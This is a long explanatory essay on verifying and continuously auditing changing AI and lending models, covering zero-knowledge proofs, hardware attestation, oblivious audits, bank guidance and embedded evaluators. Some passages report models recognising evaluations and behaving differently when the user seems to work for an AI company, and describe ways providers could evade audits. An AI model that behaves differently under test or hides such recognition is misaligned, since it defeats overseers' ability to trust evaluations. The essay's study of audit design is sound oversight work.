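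The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension. Ajarra and Basu prove that a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to this dimension. Any finite list of models is also strongly auditable. A class with infinite VC dimension, such as neural networks that may grow without limit, is neither weakly nor strongly auditable. Some infinite classes have a finite VC dimension, such as neural networks of a fixed size. An auditor cannot list every acceptable model in these classes, so Ajarra and Basu sample models and estimate the share that is acceptable, which they call the prospect ratio.

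A class of models can be auditable in theory and still require more data than a lender has. For a finite list of M models, one bound on the number of cases needed is proportional to (18/ε²) × ln(8M/δ), where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. For 1,000 candidate models, an error of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the expression comes to about 86,000 cases, or more than eight months of the lender's applications. Bounds of this kind usually overstate the number needed.

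Ajarra and Basu used far fewer labelled cases in their experiments. They audited a logistic regression model on the COMPAS reoffending data and on data about school students, with neural networks or random forests (large collections of decision trees) as the possible replacements. With 1,000 labelled cases, their estimate of the share of acceptable models was within half a percentage point of the true share. The results for the gap itself are less clear. The error is below the tolerance of 0.005 in the text, but the summary table lists it as 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the students. With an error of 0.023, the lender's impact ratio for April could be anywhere between 0.73 and 0.84, so the auditor could not tell whether April's version passed.

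### The same gap with different people

A model in the prospect class can preserve the gap between groups and still reverse most individual decisions. Take ten applicants from each group.

| | Old version approves | New version approves |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, applicants 1 to 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Group B, applicants 1 to 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

Both versions approve 40% of group A and 30% of group B, but they disagree about 14 of the 20 people. An ordinary monthly refit would change far fewer decisions, but the definition of the prospect class allows a change this large. Even a lottery with the same approval rate for each group would qualify if the lender had listed it.

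Since Ajarra and Basu's framework can also handle prediction error, an auditor could require a new version to preserve both the gap and the error rate. That would rule out the lottery, but it would still allow a model to be replaced by an equally accurate one that makes different mistakes. The auditor could also limit the share of decisions that change, though this would block corrections as well as new errors.

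### Retraining that keeps most of a decision tree

A lender can limit changed decisions more directly if its model is a decision tree. A tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, such as whether income is above a certain amount, and each set of answers leads to a decision. Ordinary retraining often produces an entirely different tree, so an auditor has to start again. *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* (Simmons, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm called Keep-Regrow that retains as much of the old tree as possible.

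The algorithm penalizes every possible tree by the number of training cases the tree gets wrong, plus α for each node (a question or a final decision), plus β for each node that was not in the old tree. Starting from the top, it either keeps a question or replaces it along with everything below. If β is 1, the algorithm will replace a branch of three nodes with a new branch of the same size only if this reduces the number of errors by more than three.

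Simmons and colleagues tested this on six datasets, with up to ten batches of 1,000 training cases and 100,000 test cases. With β set to 1, the updated trees were only a fraction of a percentage point less accurate than fully retrained ones and more similar to their predecessors. The datasets covered subjects such as particle physics, poker hands and forest cover, so the experiments don't show what happens to gaps between groups of people. The best β also depends on the amount of data. Correcting three of the 135,000 loans in the lender's 36 months of records is a trivial change, so the lender would need a much higher β to keep its tree stable.

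An applicant whose path contains only old nodes gets the same decision as before, so an auditor can count the people who reach a new node and examine only those branches. But small changes can still matter. Suppose new branches handle 2% of each group, and the old tree refused all of these people in group A and approved all of them in group B. If the new branches reverse every one of those decisions, group A's approval rate rises from 40% to 42% and group B's falls from 35% to 33%, which is enough to lower the ratio from January's value to April's.

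### Committing to a version

A restriction on updates is useful only if the lender runs a permitted version. A workshop on verifying AI paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such proof could let an auditor or user tell whether a model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

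The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces an unrelated string, and with a secure function nobody can find two files that give the same string. The lender could use a commitment as follows:

1. It puts the model's weights, the approval threshold and the code that prepares applications into one file.
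2. It adds a secret random number, calculates the hash and gives it to the regulator, who records the date. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guess.
3. The auditor tests the system and puts the hash in the report.
4. In a later dispute, the lender hands over the file and the random number. The regulator recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the report.

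If the strings match, the lender has produced the file that it committed to in January. The match shows that the auditor tested that file only if the auditor calculated the hash independently. It doesn't show that the file was used for any particular decision, because the lender could keep the January file and run a different one. A tamper-evident log could link each decision to the commitment in force at the time, but someone would still have to confirm that the log matches what ran.

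The hash also doesn't show how much the model has changed. A refit that alters one weight in its last decimal place produces a different hash, as does a completely new model. If a lender's model is audited in January and retrained every month, the hashes will differ from February onwards, as the lender would expect, so the mismatch adds no new information.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter while a program is running. When the lender loads its model there, the processor calculates a hash of the software and model and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Through this process, called remote attestation, a regulator can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the one in the audit report. If the protected program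 also signs each decision, the regulator can link a refusal to a model version without having a copy of the model.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", in which safety tests run inside secure hardware. Outsiders can then verify which model the auditor tested, under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results. A lender could repeat such a test automatically on each monthly version, using the auditor's program and test cases.

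In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), Song points out that attestation moves trust to the chip company's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Attestation also works only on particular processors. A regulator might reasonably accept these risks for a lender, which is unlikely to attack its own chips, but be more careful with a company that has the skill and motive to do so.

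### Zero-knowledge proofs of an audit result

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The lender could prove that the model behind a particular commitment has an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on the auditor's test cases, while keeping the model's weights private. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip manufacturer.

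*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that covers training as well as testing. The company first publishes a commitment to each record in its training data. Public random numbers then determine the order in which training uses the records, so the company can't choose it. The company produces a proof for each training step that it updated the weights correctly, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, such as a calculation of group disparities, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

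This suits a system that keeps changing, because the company can produce a new proof for every version without giving an auditor access to the model. For small models, the cost was modest even in 2024. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues audited a film recommender for signs that it was suppressing particular items. An estimate within five percentage points cost $0.42, and one within a single point cost $10.59. Their audit of group disparities covered an image dataset with 1,020 training pictures and cost $108. Proving the training was more expensive, and one audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. Checking a single proof took about a hundredth of a second.

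The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, a more specialised tool for lending models. It produces proofs that a company trained a decision tree under fairness constraints, while keeping the data and the tree secret. A regulator who received such a proof each month would know that every new tree had met the constraints during training.

ZkAudit reveals the design of a model, though not its weights, and it doesn't protect against false data. If the lender left its worst cases out of the records before committing to them, every later proof would be valid but misleading. A company therefore shouldn't be the only party that chooses or supplies the data for its audit.

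### Proofs for large language models

An employer that rents a language model to screen applicants would want the provider to prove which model gave each answer. By November 2026, researchers had produced zero-knowledge proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* had called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions.

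Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that it produced each response. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), proving takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model. *Maverick* (2026) reports that, on one high-end graphics processor, proving the next token (a word or part of a word) after a prompt of 1,024 tokens took 58.8 seconds, and checking the proof took about 21 seconds. Working in batches is faster. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) gives a rate of about 111 tokens of text per second in batches of 24 requests, which works out at roughly nine seconds per proof.

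By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one output token. That could be enough for a hiring tool that answers "yes" or "no", but a CV and a job description might not fit in 1,024 tokens, which is about 750 English words. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole replies and handles up to 16,384 tokens, though on smaller models. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a request of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds to prove and costs 6.4 cents. An employer that screened 10,000 applicants a month would pay about $640 a month.

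| System | Largest model with a reported proof | What a proof covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | Small image and recommendation models | Training, and the result of an audit | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion parameters | A whole reply | 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (*Maverick*) | 400 billion parameters | One token, by default | 58.8 seconds to prove, about 21 to check |

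Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would disclose a secret model's weights. The employer would reach that number in two months, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems' proofs also apply to a modified version of the model. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and the other requests being processed. An exact proof requires the provider to run a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Its whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. An auditor who measured bias in the original cannot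 assume that the whole-number version has exactly the same bias, and should test the version that the proofs cover.

Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this problem by checking random samples of the calculations in a model that runs normally. With the default settings, however, a provider could still pass if it did just under half of the computation wrongly, or replaced just under half of the generated tokens, on every response. Those settings should catch a provider that routes an entire request to a cheaper model. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work needed for a proof by a factor of about 6.6. A complete proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

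Lighter checks can be very fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a full record of a calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier system's complete proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. The faster method opens only selected parts of the record, so it gives less certainty about the rest. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request and sampling for a continuous stream of decisions. That division would suit the lender, which could prove the audit result for each monthly version and check only a sample of individual decisions.

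Proofs of how a company trained a language model are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. The proving time for a 512-token challenge ranged from 15.7 seconds for the smallest model to 130.6 seconds for the largest. Real training runs process billions of tokens or more.

### Comparing samples of outputs

All these proofs need the provider's cooperation. If the provider offers no proof and gives little or no notice of changes, an employer can still test the answers it receives.

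If an unchanged system always gives the same application the same answer, an auditor can easily check for changes by keeping a set of applications and resubmitting them later. Any different answer shows that something has changed. If a new version changes 6% of decisions, 50 randomly chosen applications have a 95% chance of revealing it. If it changes only 0.7%, the same 50 have a 30% chance, and the auditor needs about 430 to reach 95%.

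Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin therefore proposed "model equality testing", in which the auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the service, then tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Facchini's comparison of GPT-4.1 across a year, with 5,400 answers at each date, uses the same principle.

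The number of answers an auditor needs to detect a replaced model depends heavily on how much the results change. Suppose the old model recommends 40% of a fixed set of applicants and its replacement recommends 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,470 answers from each model. If the provider sends only a tenth of requests to the replacement, the overall rate drops by half a percentage point, and the auditor needs about 150,000 answers from the old model and as many from the mixed service. Tests that compare whole texts can need fewer answers because they use more information than a single recommendation, but they also need more answers when the replacement handles fewer requests. Song, citing Gao, Liang and Guestrin among others, considers substitution undetectable from the visible text when it affects only a small share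 of requests.

Text comparisons can also wrongly indicate that a provider has replaced the model. A provider may add hidden instructions to every request, and according to *AgentProv* (2026) these can alter the text enough to cause this error. Some services also discard the text when a model uses a tool such as a search engine, which leaves nothing to compare. *AgentProv* therefore examines how a model uses its tools instead of what it writes.

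Detecting a change to a model is far easier with more information from inside it. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a method called Activation-DiFR that compares compressed records of a model's internal calculations. From just two output tokens, it distinguished almost perfectly between the original model and a version that the provider had compressed to 4-bit numbers. But Song points out that fingerprinting methods of this kind work when the verifier has the model's weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used. An employer that rents a closed model doesn't have the weights and often has only part of the prompt.

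### When the company recognises the auditor

Every comparison of outputs assumes that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams there, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced the systematic checks that would have reduced scams overall.

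A lender could mislead an auditor with even less effort. Suppose the auditor submits 500 test applications from each group to April's version, which approves 210 from group A and 165 from group B, a ratio of 0.79. If the lender changes three of group B's refusals to approvals, the ratio becomes 168/210, or 0.8, and the lender passes. The auditor might already know the true answers to 50 of the 1,000 applications, for example from decisions the lender made about real applicants. Even if the lender can't recognise these 50, the chance that they include at least one of the three altered answers is only about 14%.

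Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding which answers the auditor will use. The lender must answer a much larger set of applications, say 10,000. The auditor then retrieves 1,000 of the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the lender from learning which ones. To be 95% sure of passing, the lender would have to alter about 250 of the 10,000 answers. If the auditor already knows what 50 of the retrieved answers should be, its chance of catching the lender rises to about 72%. The method requires little computation and no change to the model, so a regulator could use it long before it becomes practical to compute a proof for every decision.

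### Changed applicants and the wrong measure

Suppose the lender stops retraining and can prove that January's version made every decision this year. By the autumn, the share of group B's applicants with short credit histories has risen from 50% to 65%, which lowers the group's approval rate from 35% to 30.5%. If group A's rate stays at 40%, the ratio of B's rate to A's falls to 0.76. The commitment still matches, the hardware signatures are valid, and a comparison on the old test applications shows no difference, because the model has not changed. These checks don't detect a change in the applicants. The prospect class has the same limitation, since an auditor selects it using data from the time of the audit.

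A proof about current data would reveal the fall. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite a 2025 protocol by Franzese and others that certifies fairness on the data a system receives in use. The lender could apply such a protocol to each month's applicants, which would mean taking a new measurement every month instead of extending the old one.

Better cryptography can't show whether the auditor measured the right thing. In the dispute over COMPAS, a valid proof that the scores were calibrated would not have resolved ProPublica's objection about false positives.

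## Continuous auditing and who carries it out

The lender could have software take its monthly measurement, or take it every night just as easily. Accountants have worked on this practice, called continuous auditing, since the late 1980s, because company records were changing too quickly for auditors to check them only on occasional visits.

### From telephone bills to AI

In 1989 two accounting researchers, Groomer and Murthy, proposed building audit tests into a company's database software to check transactions as it processed them. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper's system at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, instead checked AT&T's billing data from outside the billing software. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991) describes how their system took regular measurements, compared them with the values auditors expected, and raised an alarm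 when the two differed by too much. For example, an auditor could use such a system to compare the number of calls on a day's bills with the number the network had carried.

How an audited company could interfere with a continuous audit depends on where the test runs. A test inside a lender's software can cover every decision, but the lender's programmers could switch it off. A separate program can belong to the auditor, but it covers only the data that the lender sends, so the lender could leave records out.

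In 1999 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defined continuous auditing as a method by which independent auditors give written assurance in a series of reports, issued during the events they cover or shortly afterwards. In 2018 Eulerich and Kalinichenko combined later definitions and described it as a nearly real-time software system that tests defined objects against predetermined criteria and reports exceptions to the auditor. Minkkinen and colleagues adapted this definition to describe a system that continuously and automatically audits an AI system for consistency with relevant norms and standards. They left out "principles" because a program cannot test for fairness until somebody has turned it into a standard, such as a minimum impact ratio.

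Only the 1999 definition requires the auditors to be independent. Without that requirement, a lender could install the software, send the results to the people who built the model and call it an audit. An automated test should count as continuous auditing only if somebody who does not run the system receives the results.

### Monitoring, frequent audits and supervision

Suppose a program calculates the lender's impact ratio every night. If the head of lending receives the result and can change the limit or stop the test, the lender is monitoring its own system. If an auditor set the limit and receives the result, and the head of lending can't overrule the auditor, the same calculation is part of a continuous audit.

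| | Who starts the check | Who receives the result | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The operator's staff or software | The operator's staff | Change the system |
| Frequent periodic audit | An auditor, on each visit | The auditor | Investigate and report |
| Continuous auditing | Software, using the auditor's criteria | An auditor independent of operations | Investigate and report |
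| Regulatory supervision | A public authority | The same authority | Order changes or impose penalties |

An auditor who visits every month might calculate the same ratio as a program that runs every night, only later. But the auditor can also follow a hunch, while the program measures only what someone programmed it to measure. Supervision is broader than either, since a bank supervisor also examines things like capital and management. A supervisor could use the results of a continuous audit without running one.

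### Tools that qualify

Minkkinen and colleagues looked for existing tools and frameworks that could support continuous auditing of AI. They gave each one a point for each of six criteria it met: working in real time, repeating regularly, collecting data, running automatically, using predetermined criteria and fulfilling a legal requirement. They considered those with five or six points highly suitable. They reported that 7 of 35 qualified, although their published scores list 8 of 38.

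They singled out two tools, Fairlearn and capAI. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, measures differences in how a model treats groups and can adjust the model to reduce them. capAI is a procedure for checking a system against the EU AI Act, with an internal review protocol, an external scorecard and a summary data sheet. Neither is a complete continuous audit. Fairlearn could calculate the lender's ratio, but somebody would have to supply the decisions, schedule the test and deal with the result, and people have to carry out much of capAI.

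The scoring was also generous, because two of the eight high scorers did not meet the criterion of regular repetition, which Minkkinen and colleagues considered essential to continuous auditing. None of the six criteria concerns who receives the results, so a tool could get full marks while reporting only to the team that built the model. The study describes the field in 2022, and the researchers called their conclusions provisional.

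They expected internal auditors to be the main users because continuous auditing requires constant access to the system. They thought the division of work between internal and external auditors might change as the market for AI audits developed.

### One cycle at the lender

Before April, the auditor and the lender agree in writing on what the program will measure. It will count final decisions on all complete applications, restarting the count with each new version of the model. Once a version has decided 5,000 applications, the program will compare that version's impact ratio every night with a limit of 0.8. Neither side may change the limit after seeing a result.

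The lender's decision software sends a copy of each decision to the auditor's program, with the version that made it and the applicant's group. By the middle of April, the new version has decided 2,500 applications from each group. It has approved 1,050 people in group A and 825 in group B, so the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.79. The program sends the auditor an exception report that lists the version, the dates, the counts and the limit.

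By then the lender has refused 1,675 applicants from group B, and it will refuse as many again by the end of the month if nothing changes. An audit that started only after a full month below 0.8 would come too late for all of them. But half a month's decisions leave a wide margin of error, from about 0.73 to 0.84, so the auditor treats the alarm as a reason to investigate, not proof of a breach.

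The auditor first looks for missing or duplicated records, then compares April's applicants with January's. The share of group B with short credit histories has risen from 50% to 57%, but the model approves applicants with short and long histories at the same rates as in January. The auditor then asks the lender to run January's version on April's applications. That version approves 40% of group A and 33% of group B, a ratio of 0.82. Retraining has therefore raised group A's approval rate, while a change in the applicants has lowered group B's.

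The lender could now return to January's version. That would bring the ratio back above the limit, but only by approving about 50 fewer people from group A in the second half of April, and no additional people from group B would be approved. A rule requiring a rollback after every alarm would produce this result automatically.

If the lender keeps April's version in use, it has to explain why it refuses so many people with short histories, perhaps by showing that similar borrowers often failed to repay. It could also suspend automatic refusals for this part of group B and have loan officers review the files. They would have about 1,140 files to review in two weeks, which would take 570 hours at half an hour each. Retraining the model to fix the problem would probably take longer. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that operators often have to correct a deployed system faster than full retraining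 allows.

The lender's managers should make this choice, because they are accountable for it. The auditor records the alarm, the findings, the decision and the managers' reasons, and checks whether the decision had the intended effect. With that record, a regulator could question the lender about how it responded to the alarm, as well as about its ratio.

### Live decisions and recognised tests

Auditors often test a system on cases they have prepared, but the system may behave differently in a test than in normal use. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A language model might recognise a test by itself, which a simple credit-scoring formula cannot do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's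 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

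These findings give the auditor of a hiring tool a reason to examine decisions about real applicants, where the model has no test to recognise, although they do not show that such a tool treats test CVs differently. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. A lender or employer therefore still needs tests before release, even if it checks every later decision.

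Live data also make causes harder to identify because real applicants, unlike Facchini's invented founders, differ in many ways at once. An auditor could get some of the benefits of both methods by copying real applications, changing one detail in each copy and submitting the copies among the day's ordinary applications. The employer would have to remove the copies before they affected anybody's place on a shortlist.

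### Where continuous auditing can fail

An auditor who works with a system every day may gradually start helping to run it. If the lender's auditor had recommended a rollback in April, they would be judging their own advice in May. Mökander argues for auditing partly because the auditor's operational independence makes an evaluation more objective. Companies can protect this independence by separating three roles: managers run the system, risk specialists check it, and internal auditors examine whether both groups do their jobs. Under this arrangement, the auditor can ask for an explanation of April's ratio but should leave the remedy to the managers.

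The auditor's own software may contain errors too. Minkkinen and colleagues warn of an endless regress in which each auditing system needs another one to audit it. They recommend keeping the software simple and transparent, and suggest that certification might help. In the lender's case, a second person could recalculate the ratio from the counts in a few minutes. An AI model that reads thousands of loan files and looks for unfairness would be much harder to check. The chain of audits also has to end with a forum, such as a regulator.

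A more serious problem is that the lender supplies the data. If it left 90 of April's 3,350 refusals in group B out of the feed, the ratio would rise from 0.79 to 0.8 and the version would pass. The auditor could look for gaps by comparing the feed with records the lender does not control. If the lender orders a credit report on every applicant, the credit bureau should have 10,000 requests for April, but the feed would contain only 9,910 decisions. The auditor could also ask a sample of applicants what the lender told them. These checks would miss people whom the lender turned away before ordering a report or recording an application, so the auditor also needs to examine how applications enter the system.

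If the lender knows exactly what the program measures, it can also improve the figure without treating applicants better. It could approve more group B applicants for a tenth of the amount they requested, and each of these loans would count as an approval. Keeping the measure secret would discourage this, but it would be unfair to judge the lender by a standard it had never seen. The auditor could instead publish the main standard and reserve the right to examine related results, such as loan amounts, interest rates and decision times, without notice. An unexpected change in one of these would prompt questions but would not be an automatic failure.

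Many continuous audits produce more alarms than anybody can investigate. If the lender tested ten measures in each of 20 branches every night, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce two false alarms a night, or about 60 a month. Staff would soon learn to ignore them, and might then ignore a real one. The lender could start with a few important measures and give each alarm to a named person with a deadline. An alarm still unanswered after the deadline should go to someone more senior, and eventually to the regulator. Somebody also has to check that the people answering alarms actually investigate them.

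A small company may not have enough money or data for continuous auditing. The calculation costs almost nothing, but a skilled person has to investigate the exceptions. Suppose an employer screens 20 people from each group in a month and shortlists eight from one and seven from the other. The ratio is 0.875, but one fewer person on the second list would reduce it to 0.75, so a nightly alarm would be useless to this employer. The vendor of the hiring tool could combine results from all its customers and pay one independent auditor to test them. This would spread the cost, but it could hide problems at a single employer that used unusual settings, so the employer would still need an occasional audit of its own decisions.

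### Guidance for American banks

American banks already check their models in a way that resembles parts of continuous auditing. From 2011, they did so under regulatory guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

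Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, which means checking its design, performance and limits. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should restrict how staff use the model or watch it more closely. Through ongoing monitoring, the bank then checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. How often a bank repeats this work depends partly on how important the model is and how often and how much it changes. The regulators set no timetable for a model that the bank retrains every month.

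The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", or critical analysis by objective experts with enough influence to get a model changed. A junior analyst who noticed April's ratio but could not get managers to respond would not qualify. If a bank involves internal auditors, they generally check that the people validating models are rigorous and follow the bank's policies, rather than validating models themselves. This keeps them at some distance from daily operations. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even when the vendor withholds the code and data.

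The guidance offers applicants less than this list suggests. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model that predicts repayment well but approves group B less often might raise no concern unless the bank expected a lawsuit or a fine. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the office's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

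The new guidance is not binding either. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The old guidance expected banks to review each model at least once a year. The new guidance drops this expectation, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, though a bank may continue the practice for its most important models.

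In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender is a large bank, the guidance still covers its credit model, because conventional machine learning remains in scope. It does not cover a rented language model that summarises loan files for the officers, even though the provider could replace that model without the bank noticing. The regulators expect a bank's general risk management to determine the controls for such tools. A critic in American Banker objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. In April the OCC said the regulators planned to request information soon about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

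### Examiners and evaluators on the premises

Besides issuing guidance, American regulators have long stationed their own examiners inside the largest banks. A resident examiner can follow the bank's affairs all year and question its staff in person. The bank cannot dismiss the examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to make changes. Federal law also bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw for a year after they leave the regulator.

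These protections do not guarantee that examiners will be willing to confront the bank. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in which some colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision. Examiners' reports are also confidential, so a refused applicant could not use one to find out how a lender's model treated group B.

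AI companies have begun to try a voluntary version of continuous auditing. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its examination, earlier in the year, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

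METR's first large assessment from inside Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. This was a single on-site investigation, so it was not a continuous audit as Minkkinen and colleagues define it, but it shows what an outsider can do with access that normally only internal auditors have.

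METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could publish that conclusion freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

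The redactions matter because the result depends on how the data are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. He adds that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models had limits. Readers can see how uncertain the estimate is, but they cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's choice of about two times.

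METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a company report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. It disagreed again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. It had read a private version of the report for that review. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. An outsider who had read only the public version could not have found this difference.

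These disagreements are good evidence that METR was willing to criticise its host in 2026, but weaker evidence of how evaluators behave after years of working beside the same people. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people, since a million documents may be as useless to them as none. Rotating evaluators regularly could ease this conflict, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

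Chiodo and Edwards were responding to an essay of 12 September by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards replied that redactions would be a political and commercial question, not a technical one. A lender could also call an embarrassing ratio commercially sensitive. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the auditor to send it the complete report, even if the public received a shorter one.

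In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and internal evaluators at the leading developers, and would let the government block risky training. A legal duty would remove one weakness of METR's position, which is that Anthropic grants the access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

The SAFE AI Act, a bill drafted in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. As with resident bank examiners, the company could not choose or dismiss the evaluators, but they could still grow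 too close to its staff.

Auditors might also be hard to recruit. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't properly audit a role it has no counterpart for. For a company that builds advanced AI, that could mean dozens of specialists whom the company would also like to hire. The lender's auditor needs a much smaller team, perhaps a statistician, a credit specialist and somebody who understands how the data reach the audit program.

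## Repeated testing without false alarms or missed changes

A program that tests the lender's decisions every night can raise a false alarm each time. Suppose an auditor tests once a month whether the gap between the groups' approval rates has moved from January's five points, using the usual 5% significance level. If the gap hasn't changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that twelve independent tests all avoid one is 0.95^12, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 52 weekly tests, that chance rises to 93%.

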